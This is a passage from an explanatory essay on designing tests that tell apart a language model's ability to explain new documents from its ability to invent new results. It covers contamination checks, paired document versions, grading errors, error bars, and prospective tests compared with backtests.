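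A mathematician also starts from agreed axioms, and a correct proof stays correct whatever anyone measures later. A scientist has to decide which observations to trust, which ones need explaining and what to measure next, and a theory that fits every measurement so far can fail on the next one. The four results give no direct evidence about how well models make these decisions. But they do show that a model can go beyond what people have already written, which removes one general reason for doubting that models could make them.

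## How should a test that separates the two be built?

Explanation and invention need different tests. Testers can test explanation by writing new documents and working out the right answers in advance. To test invention, they need problems that nobody has solved and a reliable way to recognise a solution.

### State the claim

A testable claim specifies a model, a task and a comparison. "Models only repeat what they have learned" is too vague, but testers could check whether a particular model gets worse at applying a document's rules when the document contradicts what the model has learned, and whether its performance drops more on that task than on extraction. They should also write down beforehand which result would count against the claim.

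Claims of no difference need particular care, because a small test will often miss a real one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests to support such claims. Suppose the testers want to show that contradiction does no extra harm to application. They first choose the largest difference they would ignore, say 5 points in either direction. They can claim equivalence only if the whole 95% interval fits inside that range. An interval from −10 to 12 points does not, because although it includes zero, it is also compatible with a large effect.

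### Write new documents

The safest way to get a document that a model hasn't seen is to make one up. Testers also control every fact in it, which they can't do with a real document such as this week's laboratory report. But a made-up name can turn out to be real. "Velite", for example, is also a word for a light infantryman of the Roman Republic. That does no harm, but sharing a name with a real alloy would be a problem. Tighidet and colleagues checked their invented names against Wikipedia and the web. Their reviewers also had to correct almost half of the questions and answers that an AI model had drafted.

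### Check that the documents are new

Testers should record the exact version of the model and check that it came out before they wrote the documents. They should also keep some documents unpublished for testing later models, which may train on whatever the testers publish.

In the closed-book control, the model gets the question without the document. If it still gives velite's resistance at 30 °C, the figure has leaked or is easy to guess. Asking the model, also without the document, how heating changes the resistance of an ordinary alloy shows whether it has learned an expectation that the velite document contradicts.

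Checking only a few documents is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the others. *IdeaScientist* (2026) tests systems that propose research directions, using papers from January 2026 onwards as targets. It asked each of five models about ten of the papers and found no reliable recall. But even if a model recognised none of the ten, it could have seen up to about a quarter of all the papers, at the 95% confidence level. *IdeaScientist* acknowledges that some contamination may remain.

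Another approach is membership inference, which looks for signs in a model's behaviour that a text was in its training data. Many methods measure how well the model predicts the text. Researchers usually report a method's accuracy as an AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen training text higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 such methods on models whose training data is public. They matched the seen and unseen texts for wording and, where possible, quality and date. The best methods reached an average AUC of 0.68. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen texts would catch only about 16% of the seen ones. In *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Janicki and Kanoulas (2026) found an AUC of about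 0.5 for methods that can use only a chatbot's answers.

Some earlier methods looked better than they were because the seen and unseen texts were badly matched. If all the seen texts date from before 2017 and all the unseen ones from after 2023, a program can separate them by vocabulary. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that "blind" methods, which never use the model, can do far better than published ones on such comparisons.

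Testing a whole set of documents together is easier in principle, because weak signals add up. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three methods of this kind in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* and got the right answer in only 201 of 335 trials. They conclude that knowing what went into the training data is more reliable.

A negative result may only mean that the check was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the number of documents m that a check needs:

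m ≈ (2.49 / (α × e))²

Here α is the share of documents that leaked, and e is the distance between the average scores of seen and unseen texts, in standard deviations. The formula assumes a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real leak. With the same bell curves as before, an AUC of 0.68 corresponds to an e of about 0.66. A check on 200 documents would then be likely to detect a leak only if at least about 27% of them had leaked. Shihab and colleagues found that the formula can be unreliable for small samples, but it still shows that 40 of the 200 documents could have leaked without the check detecting it.

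### Write each document in two versions

To measure the effect of contradiction, testers need two versions of each document, one that agrees with what the model has learned and one that contradicts it. For velite, they can reverse the order of the readings.

| | Agrees with learned knowledge | Contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance at 10, 20, 30 and 40 °C | 2.0, 2.4, 3.0 and 4.0 ohms | 4.0, 3.0, 2.4 and 2.0 ohms |
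| Stated limit | Do not run below 2.5 ohms | Do not run below 2.5 ohms |
| Extraction: what is the resistance at 40 °C? | 4.0 ohms | 2.0 ohms |
| Summarisation: what must the summary include? | The resistance rises with heat, and the limit | The resistance falls with heat, and the limit |
| Application: is it allowed to run the rod at 30 °C? | Yes | No |
| Induction: what law fits the readings? | R = 120/(70 − T) | R = 120/(T + 20) |

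Both versions have the same sentences, numbers and length, and the arithmetic is about equally hard. The questions should be explicitly about what the document reports, and the model should get each version in a separate conversation.

If testers used only the application question, a model that always answers "no" would be right about the contradicting version and wrong about the agreeing one, so it would seem to do better under contradiction. Asking some of the questions about 10 °C instead solves this, because the right answer is then "no" for the agreeing version and "yes" for the contradicting one.

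A third version can help separate the effect of contradiction from that of unfamiliarity. Testers could replace "resistance" with an invented property that a model has no reason to expect to rise or fall. If scores on this version are as high as on the agreeing one, the contradiction probably causes the lower scores on the contradicting version.

### Match difficulty and test people too

Extraction is usually easier than application, which makes results on the two tasks difficult to compare. Testers can make extraction harder by adding readings from other rods, or make application easier by choosing temperatures further from the limit. They should adjust the difficulty on spare documents until the model scores about the same on both tasks when nothing contradicts its knowledge.

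People should answer the same questions, with each person seeing only one version of a document. If their scores on application also fall when the document contradicts known physics, the difficulty isn't unique to models. The participants should include people who know enough physics to expect a metal's resistance to rise with temperature. If most physicists disagree with the answer key, the key is probably wrong or the question ambiguous.

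### Fix the grading before running the test

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Yale University, shows how much damage bad grading can do. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol 502 questions from four physics benchmarks. The benchmarks' own graders rejected its answers to 250 of the questions, and physics PhD students then reviewed them.

| Reason for the rejection | Answers |
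|---|---|
| The question or the reference answer was faulty | 143 |
| The answer was correct but the grader rejected it | 95 |
| The model made a real error | 12 |

In one case, the reference answer for the tension in a rope was √6P/18, where P is a weight. The model answered P/(3√6), which is the same quantity, but an automatic grader gave it no credit. Another question asked how long an electron took to reach a detector, without giving a speed or a distance. The model replied that there was not enough information to answer, and the grader marked this wrong because the reference answer was 33 nanoseconds.

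The 12 out of 250 is not the model's error rate. On two of the benchmarks, reviewers saw an answer only if the model had failed all of its attempts at the question, up to five. On the corrected questions from one of these, HLE-Physics, about 21% of the model's attempts still failed. With two more benchmarks, which specialists audited differently, the total is 19 real errors among 308 faults.

Some of the classifications are also debatable. When two reviewers assessed the same answer, they disagreed in 56 of 196 cases, and a third decided. The reviewers had also read a preliminary review by an AI model, which may have influenced them.

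The rise in scores also needs careful reading. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47% to 79% after the researchers dropped 86 of the 202 questions. If the model had scored zero on those 86, dropping them alone would have raised its score to 82%. Faulty questions should be removed, but the reviewers looked for them only among rejected answers, so a faulty question stayed in the test if the model's answer happened to match the key. The finding that most rejections were mistaken is still convincing, and it means the original scores badly understated the model's ability.

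When a test compares documents that contradict textbook facts with documents that agree with them, a grader that knows the same facts as the model may wrongly reject correct answers more often for the contradicting documents. The apparent effect of contradiction could then come entirely from the grading, as with the AI judges that Kochelka and colleagues used.

Before the test, someone other than the question's author should solve each question using only the document. Numbers and yes-or-no answers are safest, and the testers should set a rule for equivalent forms and rounding. If a language model grades longer answers, the testers should first try it on answers from both versions that they know to be right or wrong. Afterwards, people should check a random sample of both accepted and rejected answers.

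### An example with 200 pairs

Suppose testers write 200 pairs of documents and ask one extraction question and one application question about each version. The results below are hypothetical.

| Task | Agreeing version | Contradicting version | Fall in points | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 94% | 90% | 4 | 0.55 |
| Application | 81% | 62% | 19 | 0.96 |

Contradiction costs application 19 − 4 = 15 points more than extraction. To see how much of this could be chance, the testers score each answer as 1 or 0 and calculate a difference for each pair of documents:

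d = (application, agreeing − application, contradicting) − (extraction, agreeing − extraction, contradicting)

If the model gets everything right except the application question about the contradicting version, d is (1 − 0) − (1 − 1) = 1. The average of d over the 200 pairs is 0.15. Suppose that its standard deviation is 0.7. The standard error is then 0.7/√200, or about 0.049, and the 95% interval is

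0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.049

or about 5 to 25 points. The extra loss is probably real, but it could be quite small or very large.

This calculation adapts the method Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which is to compare two models question by question instead of by their averages. Pairing helps when the same documents are hard in both versions, because the shared difficulty cancels out.

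Adding more questions per document would help less than in proportion to their number, because a model that misreads a document may get every question about it wrong. Miller describes a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where allowing for this made the standard error three times as large. For a test with five application questions about each of 200 documents, the simplest remedy is to average the scores within each document and then analyse the 200 averages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

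Asking the same question several times reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but it doesn't make up for having too few documents. In an example from Miller, four answers per question halve the variance, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

Testers should calculate beforehand how many documents they need. With a standard deviation of 0.7, about 170 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points, but the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,540 pairs. Testers can also check the whole procedure by running the agreeing version twice and comparing the results. Any clear difference would have to come from a fault in the procedure.

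### Points and log-odds

The last column of the table gives the falls in log-odds, where the log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Application lost nearly five times as much as extraction in points, but less than twice as much in log-odds.

The difference arises because extraction started near 100%. When a model gets nearly everything right, most questions are well within its ability, and making them all slightly harder changes few of the answers. Application started at 81%, where more questions are close to the limit of the model's ability. If contradiction lowered the log-odds by 0.55 on both tasks, extraction would fall from 94% to 90% and application from 81% to 71%. Application would lose 6 points more than extraction, even though it would be no more sensitive to contradiction on the log-odds scale.

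The contrast in log-odds is 0.96 − 0.55 = 0.41. If we treat the four scores as independent, its 95% interval is roughly −0.5 to 1.3, so on this scale the same data are compatible with no difference.

The right scale depends on the purpose. Somebody who relies on the model's answers will care that contradiction adds 19 wrong answers per 100 application questions and only 4 per 100 extraction questions. A claim that contradiction interferes more with applying a rule than with finding a fact should hold on both scales, and in this example it doesn't. Matching the starting scores in advance would have avoided most of the problem.

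When accuracy is near 100%, the ratio of error rates is another useful check, since a small drop in accuracy can mean either that a model is robust or that it was already doing badly. On the fictitious documents of Tighidet and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, less than half as much as Claude Sonnet 4.6's. But Llama had already been wrong 22% of the time on the real documents, so its errors rose by just 6%, while Claude's rose by 78%.

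### Testing invention

High scores on questions with known answers don't guarantee success on open problems. Ansari and colleagues also gave AI agents several unsolved problems in theoretical physics, and the agents didn't fully solve any. John Sous, one of the researchers, told The News International that AI will do extremely well on any well-defined problem, but that interesting physics starts when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it (*Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, 2026).

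A test of invention has to use problems without known answers. If the testers already have the answer, the most that a model can do is rediscover it. A good design has four parts:

1. The testers publish a list of unsolved problems before they start, and report the result for every one.
2. They record everything the model receives, including its instructions, documents, search results, computing budget and any messages from people.
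3. Somebody with no stake in the result checks each solution, or a proof checker does.
4. Specialists search for earlier versions of each solution that passes.

A full list of the problems attempted shows how often models succeed, which announcements of famous proofs can't show. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, measured a success rate by giving models 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, with no human help. To solve a conjecture, a model had to prove or disprove it in Lean.

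Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the conjectures, or 30%, with a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of a random subset of 100, with a limit of $200. The success rate rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference.

This rate applies only to problems like these. Another research group had used an AI model to choose conjectures that were not famous and were suited to automatic proof, and most had probably received little attention. The rate would surely be much lower for famous problems.

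The independent check can also miss errors. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) has four language models review solutions to 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. The models can grade informal arguments and partial progress, but four similar models could all accept the same mistake. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) uses programs to check solutions to over 100 mostly unsolved problems, and says this reduces the need for experts without removing it. Adamczewski says some answers that pass those checks are still best treated as conjectures, because the programs only test them numerically.

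Lean proofs avoid these weaknesses, but a Lean statement may not express the problem mathematicians had in mind. When Adamczewski ran a different checker on the 147 solutions, it rejected the proofs of five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs on which the original checker had run out of resources, bringing the total to 144.

In experimental science, a correct prediction supports an explanation but doesn't prove it. Before anyone squeezes the velite rod, testers should have the model predict its resistance under a given pressure, and they should work out what rival explanations predict. A laboratory that doesn't know which explanation came from the model can then measure the resistance.

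### Prospective tests and backtests

A test on unsolved problems is prospective, because the answers don't exist when the test begins. A backtest presents a problem as it stood at some past date and grades the model against what people found later. Backtests are faster, and the testers know that each problem has a solution. But the solution may be in the model's training data or on the web.

*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) measured how much web access matters. Seven AI agents were given 40 mathematics problems that were open at the start of 2026 but had since been solved. Each agent had three hours per problem, and two independent checkers had to accept its Lean proof. The table shows how many problems four of the agents solved.

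| Agent | No search | Search limited to pages from before 6 January 2026 | Live web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 | 5 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 2 | 15 |

Across all seven agents, 167 of the 181 successes with live web access came from attempts that had opened a page containing the solution. Without the controls, a reader could easily have mistaken these successes for discoveries.

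Even without search, a solution dated after a model's training ended may still not be new to the model. OpenAI's models had produced the key mathematics for 21 of the 40 problems, and a company's later models may have learned from its earlier ones. Yao and colleagues therefore also report a score that excludes problems solved by the same company's models or solved before the tested model's training ended. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 4 of the remaining 15.

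AI systems had originally produced the key mathematics for 27 of the 40 solutions, so the low scores without search don't establish a general limit on AI. The scores also depend on the agents' three-hour limit and on how long they keep working. Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually stopped within minutes when left alone and solved none of the problems, but it solved four when the researchers kept resuming the session.

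A common check for leaked answers in forecasting backtests can also raise false alarms. It compares a model's forecasts of events before and after its training ended, and if the earlier ones are better, people suspect that the model remembered the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, ran a version of this check on five models, using only events from after their training. Four of the five still did better on the earlier events, even though they couldn't have remembered any outcome, because a model knows more about the world close to the end of its training.

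Zhang and Stadie propose two better comparisons. One looks for a sudden drop in accuracy at the date training ended, because general knowledge should fade gradually, while the model can remember outcomes only up to that date. The other uses a control model whose training ended before all the events. If the tested model's score drops by 6 points between the earlier and later events and the control's drops by 4, the leak accounts for about 2 points, provided general knowledge fades equally fast in both models.

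Small leaks matter because even a vague memory of an outcome greatly improves a model's score. Suppose a model with no leaked information would give an event a 60% chance, and the event happens. The usual penalty is the squared error, (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, the penalty falls by three quarters, to 0.04.

Later knowledge can also enter through the test itself. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a date-restricted web search whose results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The institute became central to public debate only later, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The choice of questions can reveal answers too. A question about a company's results in 2025 suggests that the company survived until then.

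Backtests of research questions have the same problem. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) describes a system that proposed ten questions about the atmospheres of distant planets from papers written before 2021. An AI judge compared them with papers from 2021 to 2026 and found that astronomers had answered two, raised one that was still open, and partly addressed the other seven. One answered question was whether a planet had as little water as a 2017 paper had reported, and later analyses found that it had more.

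That is a good question to have picked out, but the perfect record is less impressive than it sounds. The backtest didn't compare the ten questions with others chosen at random from the same papers, and astronomers may well have touched on most of those too. The language model that worded the questions could also have learned about later research in training. One of the ten is whether observations by the James Webb Space Telescope confirmed predictions from before its launch. The telescope launched in December 2021, so nobody could have worded the question that way in 2020. Mao mentions that an editor reframed one question for the backtest, presumably this one.

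Backtests are still useful for comparing systems with little effort and for choosing which ones to test prospectively. A prospective test turns into a backtest over time, because published solutions can enter the training data of later models. Adamczewski suggests comparing later models only on the conjectures that were still unsolved when their training ended.

### What each result would show

The table assumes that the documents passed the checks for newness and that the grading is sound.

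| Result | Conclusion it allows |
|---|---|
| The model answers correctly without the document | The question doesn't test reading, however well the model does with the document |
| Extraction and application scores are high in both versions | The model can explain and use new documents of this kind, even when they contradict what it learned. There is no evidence about invention |
| Application scores are low in both versions | The model finds the task hard with or without a contradiction |
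| Application falls more than extraction under contradiction, from a similar starting score, and people's scores hold up | Learned knowledge interferes more with using the document than with restating it |
| Application falls more in points but not clearly in log-odds, as in the example | Users will see more extra errors in application, but a lower starting score may be the reason |
| People's scores fall as much as the model's | The contradicting questions are harder for everyone |
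| Induction scores are high in both versions | The model can find unstated rules that the testers already knew |
| The model solves a past problem only with the live web | The model can probably find and adapt a published solution |
| The model solves a past problem without search, and the solution appeared after its training ended | The model rediscovered a result, provided that the solution didn't reach it in some other way |
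| The model solves a listed open problem without human hints, the solution passes an independent check, and specialists find no earlier version | The model very probably invented the solution. The share of listed problems it solves estimates its success rate on similar problems with the same budget |
| The model solves none of the listed open problems | Success is rare on such problems with that setup and budget, if the list is long. The model may still be able to invent elsewhere |
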